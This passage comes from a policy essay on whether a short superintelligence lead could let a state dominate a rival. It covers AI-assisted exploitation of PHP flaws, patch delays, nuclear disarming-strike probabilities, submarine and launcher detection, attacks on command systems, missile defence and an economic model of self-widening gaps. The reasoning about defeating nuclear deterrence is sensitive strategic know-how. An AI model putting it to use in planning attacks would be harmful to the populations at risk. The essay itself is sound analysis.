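A security scare in October 2026 showed how hard it is to attack many systems at once. About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team developed working attacks with help from AI.

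PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers had started trying to exploit the flaws four days earlier and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The feared wave of break-ins had not appeared by 26 October. By then, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, but no organisation was publicly known to have been breached. The confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack.

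Experts interviewed by Greig (2026) in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* said that most of the publicly available attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs warned that a large number of attempts, or success on one server, does not mean an attack works across many different configurations. An attack would have to do so to make a military's systems fail at the same time.

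But a state with superintelligence would have had big advantages over these attackers. Many of them used hastily written programs, and the defenders knew the attacks were coming. The flaws had existed for more than a decade, so a state that found them first could have perfected its attack in secret and struck before anyone had written a fix. A reliable attack may also have been close. The head of another security company, Trail of Bits, said the company had a private version of the attack that worked on standard configurations.

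Even if its cyberattacks fail, a country might do considerable damage by making a rival afraid to leave its own computers connected. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks went offline although officials in Japan knew of no successful break-in.

Cryptography is shared even more widely than PHP. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses that they had found separately. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Neither company named the algorithms, so outsiders can only guess what an attacker could do with the weaknesses. In general, a country that could break its rival's encryption could read the rival's messages. If it could also forge digital signatures, it could disguise malicious software as a genuine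 update.

The new standards offer protection, but switching to them takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch by several years and still expect it to take until the first half of 2027. An army with thousands of old radios, vehicles and satellites would probably need much longer. Switching also would not protect messages that a rival had already intercepted and stored. But two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that a leader could not count on keeping such an advantage to itself.

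### Who fixes the flaws first

Defenders also used AI heavily in 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a speech that by November large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but added that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far AI has mostly helped criminals exploit known problems that their victims had not fixed.

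The time it takes to install fixes also affects how much a lead is worth. If the follower discovers a flaw only when its own AI catches up, then

time the flaw stays open = lead + time to install a fix.

If the leader is six months ahead and the follower installs fixes within a day, the leader can use a software flaw it discovers for about six months. If the flaw is in a power station that its operators can shut down only once a year, the leader may have up to 18 months. Slow repair can therefore make the advantage from a short lead in AI last much longer. This period ends sooner if the follower notices an attack or somebody publishes a fix.

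Many important systems are slow to fix. The NCSC wants organisations to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, but few armies or power companies could do that. Engineers must check that a fix for a radar or missile doesn't stop it from working, and the year-long delay to new F-35s shows how long such checks can take. GAO reported in 2018 that one American weapons programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Civilian infrastructure is no better protected. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to its *Cyber chief*.

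AI may not remove this disadvantage. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker usually loses very little if its AI crashes the wrong machine, but a defender's AI could cause the damage an attacker wants by crashing a hospital's computers or an air-defence radar, so people will want to check its changes first. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes, but its owners would need time to learn how far they could trust it.

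Shared software creates a dilemma for the leader that Aschenbrenner does not discuss. The United States and China both use Linux and PHP. If American companies publish fixes for the flaws their AI finds, Chinese engineers can install them too. If the government keeps the flaws secret for use in a war, American hospitals and banks remain exposed to anyone else who finds them. The December warning about cryptography helped American organisations protect themselves, but it also gave every other government a reason to hurry. The leader could avoid the dilemma by looking for flaws in software that only its rival uses, such as the programs inside Chinese-made weapons, but it would first have to get a copy.

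### What hacking could achieve alone

With a lead of several months, a country could probably steal many secrets and cause repeated failures in its rival's banks, ports, railways and power grid. It might slow the movement of troops and supplies by days or weeks. It could also steal the rival's AI models or sabotage the data centres training them, which might do more to protect the country's own lead than causing blackouts would. A small country with no nuclear weapons or powerful allies might well give in to such pressure.

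Hacking cannot hold territory, however, and it works badly against soldiers who can fight without computers. Artillery crews can aim by hand and officers can send messengers, though both are slow. Hacking does more damage to an army that relies on drones and networked weapons, so a rival that automates its forces to catch up may make itself more vulnerable to the leader.

The leader would need physical force, ready in advance, to turn a computer failure into a lasting military defeat. In a war over Taiwan, if Chinese radar failed for one night, American aircraft might be able to destroy air-defence sites with existing missiles. Engineers can restore software within days, but replacing a destroyed radar takes months or years. A lead of months would therefore be most useful to a country that already had strong conventional forces nearby.

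Such an attack would be hard to repeat, since the victim would disconnect its surviving systems and start looking for the flaw. It would also be hard to rehearse, because the leader could practise on copies of the rival's computers but could never be sure that they matched the real ones. The PHP attacks show how much small differences in configuration can matter. If the rival had nuclear weapons, the attacking government would also run the risk that the rival would mistake the sudden loss of its sensors and communications for the start of a nuclear strike.

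## Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its army and power grid, as long as a few warheads and people who can fire them survive. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. While a rival has one, even a country with superintelligence would risk its own cities by trying to conquer it.

### Why a weak state can deter a strong one

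Fearon argues that AI will not change nuclear deterrence (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection, 2025). He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that armies used to have to win on the battlefield before they could do much harm to enemy civilians, but a nuclear missile can destroy a city whose army is undefeated. A country that is losing a conventional war can therefore still ruin the winner.

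His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Without nuclear weapons, he writes, such a state would be almost helpless against a determined great power unless another protected it. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but they have not helped it make Kim Jong Un give up his.

Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. If that advantage is not enough to coerce a small nuclear state, an industrial explosion that made America ten times richer than China would not let it coerce China,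 unless it also paid for a way to remove China's warheads.

The example is weaker evidence than Fearon suggests. Nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006, because it had Chinese support and could bombard Seoul with ordinary artillery. Nuclear weapons have made the regime safer, but they are not its only protection.

Fearon also explains what nuclear weapons fail to protect. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can bid higher, even if it is weaker. Kim would probably run a greater risk to stay in power than any American president would run to remove him, but no government would run as great a risk for a distant ally or an uninhabited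 reef.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence survives, the winner of an AI race could fight and win proxy wars almost as it liked. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory, but it could no longer police the world, because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over the South China Sea. To gain more, the winner would have to neutralize the loser's nuclear weapons.

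### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), Russia had about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile in January 2026. *Current status* (2026), a web page that tracks Russia's strategic forces, puts about 1,530 of them on deployed long-range launchers. The launchers include up to 310 land-based missiles, 198 of them on trucks, and 208 missiles on 13 submarines. Sinking a submarine destroys all its missiles, so an attacker would face about 320 separate targets, as well as the bombers.

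Some of these targets matter far more than others. One of Russia's newer submarines can carry 96 warheads, the same number as 32 of its Yars missile trucks combined, based on figures in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, each on its own launcher, and each attack on a launcher succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all of them is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 300th power.

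| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance that none survives | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 99.965% | 90% | 0.1 |

A 99 per cent success rate would be exceptional for almost any military operation, but here it would still nearly guarantee retaliation. For a 90 per cent chance that every attack succeeds, each attack could have no more than about a 1 in 2,850 chance of failing.

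Real attacks would not be independent, because they would share satellites, software and assumptions. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole plan rests on one mistake, such as a kind of camouflage that the AI cannot see through, and that a tenth of the warheads would then survive. Otherwise, the attack destroys them all. Each warhead still has a 99 per cent chance of destruction, but the chance that none survives rises from 5 per cent, with independent attacks, to 90 per cent. A failed attack, however, would leave about 30 warheads instead of three. The attacker could raise the 90 per cent further only by finding the mistake, not by making its missiles more accurate.

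China looks like an easier target than Russia. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it had about 620 warheads but had deployed perhaps 34 at most, and stored the rest away from the missiles. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 34, it would have a 71 per cent chance of destroying them all. It would also have to destroy or seal the storage sites before crews could load the other 590 or so. China would probably start loading them in a serious crisis, so a disarming strike would work best before a crisis began, when a government would find it hardest to justify.

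### Finding submarines

A missile submarine survives because it is quiet and has tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed recent case that AI could find submarines. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most aerospace design and engineering and cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. A country could then afford enough radar satellites to watch all the oceans for the faint surface wakes that submarines sometimes leave. Other satellites would fire laser pulses into the water, which he thinks could reveal even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Once the satellites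 had found a submarine, underwater drones would follow it.

An article from City St George's, a university in London, adds better magnetometers to the list. According to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

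Countering a search for submarines is much cheaper than conducting one. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam sensors, or keep its submarines in home waters, where it can destroy enemy drones. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior, where no enemy navy could reach them.

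In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that people expect to make submarines easy to find. Only one, the use of AI to analyse sounds that sonar already picks up, was found to improve detection. Sanchez considers the gains modest and a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

That forecast is less reassuring if superintelligence makes research ten times faster, but part of the problem is physical. If a deep, slow submarine leaves no measurable wake, a better algorithm cannot detect one. Submarines would probably be very hard to find with today's sensors, even for a superintelligence, and nobody knows whether better sensors are possible. China has less protection at sea than Russia because it may keep only about one armed missile submarine on patrol at a time.

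### Finding mobile launchers

Countries hide truck-mounted missiles in tunnels and forests and under bridges, and move them at night or under cloud. AI has a better chance of finding these missiles than of finding submarines. Satellites already take more pictures than analysts can look at, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs for training an AI to recognize them. Radar satellites can also see through cloud.

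To destroy a mobile launcher, the attacker only needs to narrow its location to an area small enough to cover with warheads. Ten minutes after it was last seen, a launcher truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 310 square kilometres. After 30 minutes, the area is nine times as large. Continuous tracking and missiles that can change course in flight would shrink the area to almost nothing.

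Long before the present AI race, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that new technology had dramatically improved the ability to disarm an enemy. States have protected their missiles by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, and by concealing them. Accurate weapons have undercut hardening and better sensors have undercut concealment, according to the summary of a talk by Lieber at King's College London.

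Their case is strongest for silos, which cannot move. Pimpale draws on their work to argue that missiles accurate to within a few metres could destroy silos with very small nuclear warheads, which cause little fallout. A disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. As he notes, governments have started wars that bloody before. However, no government has used even a small nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

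The case is much weaker for missile submarines. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) records an objection that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. But if the United States led in AI, the vulnerability of Russian and Chinese submarines would matter instead.

Countries with missiles in silos can also launch them before an attack arrives. A land-based missile takes up to half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which leaves a little time to decide. Pimpale points out that a submarine could fire on a low path from 2,000 kilometres away and hit its target in about ten minutes. China's early-warning system is still under development, so China might not be able to react in time.

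Mobile launchers are easy to imitate. If Russia built ten convincing dummies for each of its 198 trucks, an attacker would face almost 2,200 targets, more than half the number of nuclear warheads that all countries combined had deployed in January 2026. Netting over roads and faster trucks would also make the launchers harder to find. None of these measures requires advanced AI.

Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones might avoid the shortage of warheads, because the leader could send several to every possible target. But a drone that small can carry only a tiny battery and a few grams of explosive. Something larger would have to carry it hundreds of kilometres into Russia or China. Once there, the drone could probably cut a cable or a tyre but not destroy a missile, and the crew could repair the damage unless other weapons arrived soon afterwards. If guards caught even one drone early, the target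 country would know an attack was coming.

### Stopping the order to fire

An attacker might prevent anyone from launching the missiles instead of destroying them. It could kill the leaders, jam or hack their communications, or blind the satellites that warn of an attack. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help, mainly because it could delay retaliation while other weapons hunted for submarines and launchers.

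Hackers would face a large and varied target. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American network for nuclear command and communications, while an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point puts the number above 250. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground. Hackers would also need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time.

Fearon thinks governments could enforce their air gaps much more strictly and use printed tables of random codes to protect the radio messages that must still get through. Goldstein and Salib stress that the weapons themselves can be simple. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, so a bomb like that could not be hacked. This is also a good answer to Aschenbrenner's suggestion that someone might discover a way to switch off all nuclear weapons remotely.

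The attack might even cause the launch it was supposed to prevent, because cutting communications works only if the country's forces hold their fire when they lose contact. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister. The captain opens it if he concludes that Britain has been destroyed, and it may contain an order to fire. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on authority to launch if an attack kills the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

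Goldstein and Salib expect more countries to adopt such arrangements if they fear an AI-enabled attack. A government could let more officers order a launch, or build a device that fires unless someone regularly sends it a coded message to wait. These measures would make a disarming strike much harder, but a rebellious officer or a broken radio could then start a nuclear war.

### Shooting down the missiles

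If some weapons survive, the attacker can still try to intercept them. A missile defence has to detect the launch, track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them. The United States can probably stop a single long-range missile. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's.

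The usual way to improve a defence is to add layers that can hit whatever the first one misses. Suppose each of three layers stops 90 per cent of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, only one warhead in a thousand gets through, and there is a 74 per cent chance that none of 300 lands. But if all three use the same software to recognise decoys, a warhead that gets past one may get past them all. If their failures coincide completely, the extra layers add nothing and about 30 warheads land. Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival has a decoy that works against every layer lowers the chance of stopping all 300 from 74 to about 67 per cent. If the rival does have such a decoy, all 300 might land.

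A missile defence that matched Israel's interception rate of about 86 per cent in June 2025 would let through about 42 of 300 warheads. The missiles Israel faced also had a shorter range and were easier to intercept than the missiles that would carry those warheads.

Defence is much more promising when combined with a disarming strike. If the strike destroys 99 per cent of the warheads and a defence stops 90 per cent of the rest, each warhead again has one chance in a thousand of landing. The attacker then has a 74 per cent chance of escaping unharmed, though neither the strike nor the defence is close to perfect. But surviving warheads come in groups. One Russian submarine that escaped the strike could fire 96 warheads, and about ten would get through.

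Pimpale's main argument about defence is that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. A defender loses an arms race if stopping each new $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

These prices are only illustrations, and they leave out how satellites move. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are out of reach when a missile takes off. If one in 20 is within reach of the launch site, the defender needs 20 more interceptors for each missile the rival adds there. At $100,000 each, they cost $2 million, twice as much as the missile. The rival could also add decoys for far less, and has already paid for the missiles it owns. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might produce enough interceptors to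 overcome these disadvantages, but the factories would probably take longer to build than a short lead lasts.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. Fearon suggests that a worried state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. In 2025, while at war with Russia, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into the country, hid them near airfields and used them to attack bombers. AI might get better at catching smugglers, but a government could still deter its rival by falsely claiming to have hidden bombs, because the rival could never prove that there were none.

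### What no intelligence could do

Fearon objects to arguments that give superintelligence any power not ruled out by physics. He compares them to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. If one side says AI could hack nuclear command systems, the other can answer that governments will disconnect them, and the first can reply that AI will brainwash their operators. Fearon admits that he has no answer to reliable mind control, but adds that nuclear weapons would not be the biggest worry in that case.

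He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. In his view, it could not break the laws of physics or predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private. It could not predict exactly what would happen years ahead in a system as complicated as world politics, because it could never gather enough information. It would also need many people and organisations to cooperate before its ideas became working weapons.

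Choosing a submarine's course at random protects it less than it seems to. An adversary cannot predict a course the captain picks by rolling dice, but a good enough sensor could still see where the submarine went, and a disarming strike requires detecting the submarine rather than predicting its course.

His most persuasive argument is that nobody could test a disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, against an enemy trying to spoil them. The attacker would need about 8,500 successful trials in a row to confirm, with 95 per cent confidence, that an attack fails less than once in 2,850 times. Simulations could replace many of those trials, but only if the attacker already understood the enemy's forces almost perfectly.

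Fearon slightly overstates this, because a country could rehearse the search in peacetime. It could track each Russian submarine for months, check its predictions whenever one returned to port, and practise on its own fleet. A long series of correct predictions would be real evidence that the search worked, but much weaker evidence that it would work against tricks Russia was saving for a war, such as decoys it had never switched on.

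### Geist on deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. A disarming strike depends on sensor fusion, combining reports from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. According to Fearon's summary of the argument, this can be an impossible computing problem even for a quantum computer, because the attacker has too little information and too many ways to interpret it.

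If satellites see ten similar trucks on each of three passes, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the sightings to the trucks. With clear pictures, a computer can usually find the right match quickly without trying them all. But no known method is always fast, and decoys greatly increase the number of possibilities.

Winter-Levy is not sure that the problem is impossible, and his caution seems right. Good approximations are enough for planning a convoy route, but they are less satisfactory here because the attacker must be right about every launcher and the defender can deliberately create the cases that are hardest to compute. Lack of information is an even bigger obstacle than lack of computing power. If a dummy truck looks, sounds and radiates heat like a real one, a superintelligence could tell them apart only by finding a difference that the dummy's builders had overlooked, such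 as the depth of its tyre tracks.

Geist expects AI to help the hider at least as much as the searcher. The Modern War Institute essay gives the example of underwater drones that change their sound to imitate a missile submarine. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the attacker could use deception too. They imagine a "fog of war machine" that hides a country's intentions and capabilities. It might, for instance, keep the victim's forces in port until it was too late. Such deception could make an attack more effective, but the attacker would still have to work out which of the enemy's signals were false.

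### A window before the rival adapts

Most of these countermeasures take time, which is the main weakness in the sceptics' case. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI creates new threats faster than other countries can respond. Thousands of new satellites or interceptors would be visible for years before they were ready, but better analysis of data the leader already collects would leave no visible sign.

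A lead of months could most plausibly threaten a nuclear power by helping the leading country find its rival's launchers without the rival knowing. Suppose the United States builds superintelligence in January 2030 and its analysts discover by June that they can find nearly every Chinese launcher in existing satellite data. China would not know that it needed more decoys. The United States could attack with missiles already in service, so it would not have to wait to field new weapons or build robot factories.

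Analyzing existing data can reveal only what sensors have recorded. It could find a missile truck that analysts overlooked in a picture, but not a submarine that no sensor detected. China could also take precautions without knowing about a breakthrough, since anyone can read in Situational Awareness that American AI may one day find China's missiles. Keeping more submarines at sea and more trucks on the move would help against many search methods, including some not yet invented.

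The American president would then have to believe the analysts. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI claimed to be 100 per cent certain of the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon. To act on that claim, the president would have to risk several American cities within months of the system's creation, before anyone had much experience of when the system was wrong.

### How sure the leader has to be

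Nuclear strategists disagree about how close to perfect a strike must be. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's warheads would achieve very little because the rest could still devastate the United States. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a Japanese defence study, describes an optimistic version of this view, in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. American policy has long followed a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that it is worth being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons because losing two cities, though terrible, is far better than losing 20.

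A rough calculation suggests that the optimists are right that nuclear deterrence would still discourage deliberate attacks. Suppose a government thinks that losing a few cities would be 50 times as bad as victory would be good. It should attack only if the chance of failure is below about 2 per cent. If it had to destroy 300 targets, and the chance of success against each was independent, each strike would need to be about 99.993 per cent likely to succeed. But if the government believed that nuclear war was coming anyway, it would be choosing between losing some cities and losing many, and even a fairly poor disarming strike could look attractive.

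Coercion might require much less. Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rival would have enormous leverage even without firing a missile. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A rival that suspected its deterrent no longer worked might concede without fighting.

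During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States. But it could not be sure of destroying all the Soviet weapons, and President Kennedy did not attack. The Soviet Union still withdrew its missiles from Cuba. Some historians credit American nuclear superiority, while others point to the strength of American conventional forces around Cuba. In return, the United States also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey. At most, the crisis suggests that an imperfect nuclear advantage can help win concessions on matters that are not vital to the other side.

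A country leading in AI would have trouble exploiting a rival's doubts about its nuclear deterrent for long. To convince China that its submarines were no longer safe, the United States might have to reveal where one of them was, and the Chinese navy would soon start working out how the Americans had found it. If the United States kept its method secret, China might not believe the threat. China could also reason that a government unsure of destroying every warhead would probably not attack.

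Doubt would therefore be most useful in disputes that China could accept losing, such as one over a distant reef. If the United States demanded Taiwan's independence or a new government in Beijing, the same doubt might lead China to load its stored warheads onto missiles, send its launchers into the countryside and give their crews permission to fire if they lost contact with the capital.

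## Whether a short lead becomes economic dominance

Suppose two economies are the same size, and one starts to grow by 30 per cent a year while the other keeps growing by 3 per cent. The faster economy is about 1.6 times as large after two years and about ten times as large after ten. Aschenbrenner expects growth of roughly this kind in Situational Awareness. But if the leading country is only two years ahead, and its rival then gets superintelligence and also grows by 30 per cent a year, the ratio stays at about 1.6.

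A ratio of 1.6 does not amount to dominance, since the American economy is already about one and a half times as large as China's at market exchange rates, and China still competes with the United States in most industries.

The table shows how many times larger the leader becomes than a rival that starts at the same size and grows by 3 per cent a year until it also gets superintelligence.

| Leader's yearly growth | 1-year lead | 2-year lead | 3-year lead |
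|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 300% | 3.9 | 15 | 59 |

The 100 per cent row corresponds to robot factories that copy themselves once a year, a pace that would take several years to reach.

Economic models differ widely on how much AI would speed up growth. Pruet and colleagues cite one by the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years (about 26 per cent a year) if AGI needs a training run no more than 2,500 times as large as the largest so far. In a more cautious RAND model, embracing AI agents adds 3.8 percentage points to an economy's annual growth. If two countries began with economies of equal size and one grew that much faster, its economy would be about 8 per cent larger after two years and about twice as large after 20.

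A short lead could still bring economic dominance if growth became far faster than 30 per cent a year, or if the gap kept widening after the rival had superintelligence.

### Gaps that widen by themselves

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a mathematical model to find when a gap would keep widening. By the paper's definition, a leader can have a decisive economic advantage while only slightly richer than its rival, as long as the forces widening the gap are stronger than those closing it.

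The model contains two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks five gaps between them:

- x is the gap in technology, or how much each worker can produce, whether human or AI.
- z is the gap in deployment, or how large each bloc's workforce is per person once it includes AI workers.
- h is the gap in hardware for running AI, such as chips, data centres and power supplies.
- k is the gap in other capital per person, such as machines and buildings.
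- y is the gap in income per person.

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. A gap of 0 means that they are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The income gap is

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

because capital earns about 30 per cent of income in developed economies. If the leader's technology is 1.5 times as good, its workforce twice as large and its capital 1.5 times as large, it is about 2.4 times as rich. Better technology and a larger workforce also make it profitable to invest in more machines. If investors respond fully, k rises until it equals x + z, and the leader becomes three times as rich.

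Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

change in x = s₁ + a·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = s₂ + ρ·x + b·z − τ·(z − h, if hardware is short)

change in h = s₃ + μ·y + c·h

The s terms represent the leader's head start, which lasts for a set time and then fades. If a is negative, technology spreads to the follower and the gap tends to close. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The coefficients b and c are always negative, because the follower tends to catch up in deployment and hardware.

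The other coefficients link the gaps to each other. Companies learn from running AI on real work, and β measures how much this improves their technology. Better AI attracts more use, and ρ sets the rate. The leader spends some of its extra income on hardware, and μ measures how much. If the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, τ determines how much the shortage limits deployment.

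Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful and investors respond quickly. Only the equations for x and z then matter, and Sytsma shows in an appendix that both gaps shrink to zero if

a + b < 0 and a × b > β × ρ.

When a and b are both negative, a × b measures how strongly the follower catches up. The lead shrinks only if a × b is larger than β × ρ, the strength of a loop in which better AI attracts more use and more use makes the AI better. If β × ρ is larger, even a tiny lead widens.

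A shortage of hardware slows this loop but creates another, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI on it, learns from the results and becomes richer still. The gap then widens if β × μ is greater than a × (c + μ), even when a is negative.

Two of Sytsma's examples show how much depends on these numbers. In the "scaling wall", a and b are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so catching up (0.0625) outweighs the loop (0.005). In the "development flywheel", a, b and c are all −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9, so the loop (0.81) outweighs catching up (0.04). The table shows what the equations give if the leader starts about 10 per cent ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. In the last column, hardware is scarce and μ is 0.1.

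| Years | Scaling wall, plentiful hardware | Flywheel, plentiful hardware | Flywheel, scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times as rich | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 27 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.03 | – | 3.4 |

The leader takes more than 18 years to become 100 times as rich if hardware is scarce, but less than five if it is plentiful.

The missing number in the table would be a 1 followed by 95 zeros, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The equations give absurd results because their coefficients stay the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a runaway gap would settle at a very large but finite size. The model is therefore a better guide to whether a gap would widen than to by how much.

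### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and had investors respond quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half. Each run covered 20 years.

In 2,024 runs, about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. A leader that rich could use a tenth of its income to spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware. In about a fifth of the runs, the gap was of the kind that closes by itself. In the rest, it was widening so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

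The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. When investors responded quickly, the leader became 100 times as rich in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a two-year one. The gap closed in about the same share of runs for both. In this model, the outcome depends mainly on whether the gap is self-reinforcing, which a longer lead does not change.

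The figure of one half depends on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so it is not an estimate of how likely economic dominance is. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which produced an intelligence explosion in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the 2,024 runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Such a gap appeared in nearly 80 per cent of the runs with an explosion and in only 5 or 6 per cent of the others. The loop through income and hardware caused the gap in 80 of the 82 runs that reached it without an explosion.

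This seems to favour Aschenbrenner, who expects an intelligence explosion. But a positive value of a requires much more than an explosion, because it means that the leader's advantage in technology keeps reinforcing itself for 20 years. Sytsma got his upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that only the leader had automated its AI research. A follower two years behind would automate its own research two years later, and a should then fall. It could become negative if the leader had used up the easy improvements by then. His most dramatic runs therefore describe a leader whose rival never has an intelligence explosion, which is a far greater advantage than a two-year lead.

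The timing also makes it less likely that a short lead would become economic dominance. Even in the runs with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich, and a follower two years behind would have superintelligence for about eight of those years.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still change the outcome. He took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, went back to the point when the leader was five times as rich, and changed the coefficients to represent a policy. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

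| Policy | 100-fold gaps prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Medium containment | 1% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Across the simulations, acting early helped the follower more than acting more strongly later. In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower began well before the leader was five times as rich.

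The 93 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs, and the policy would be hard to carry out. A country with a fifth of its rival's income can deny the rival chips or materials only if it controls something the rival cannot replace. China's dominance in refining rare-earth metals might qualify for a while, but a leader with superintelligence would work hard to find substitutes.

### People and chip factories

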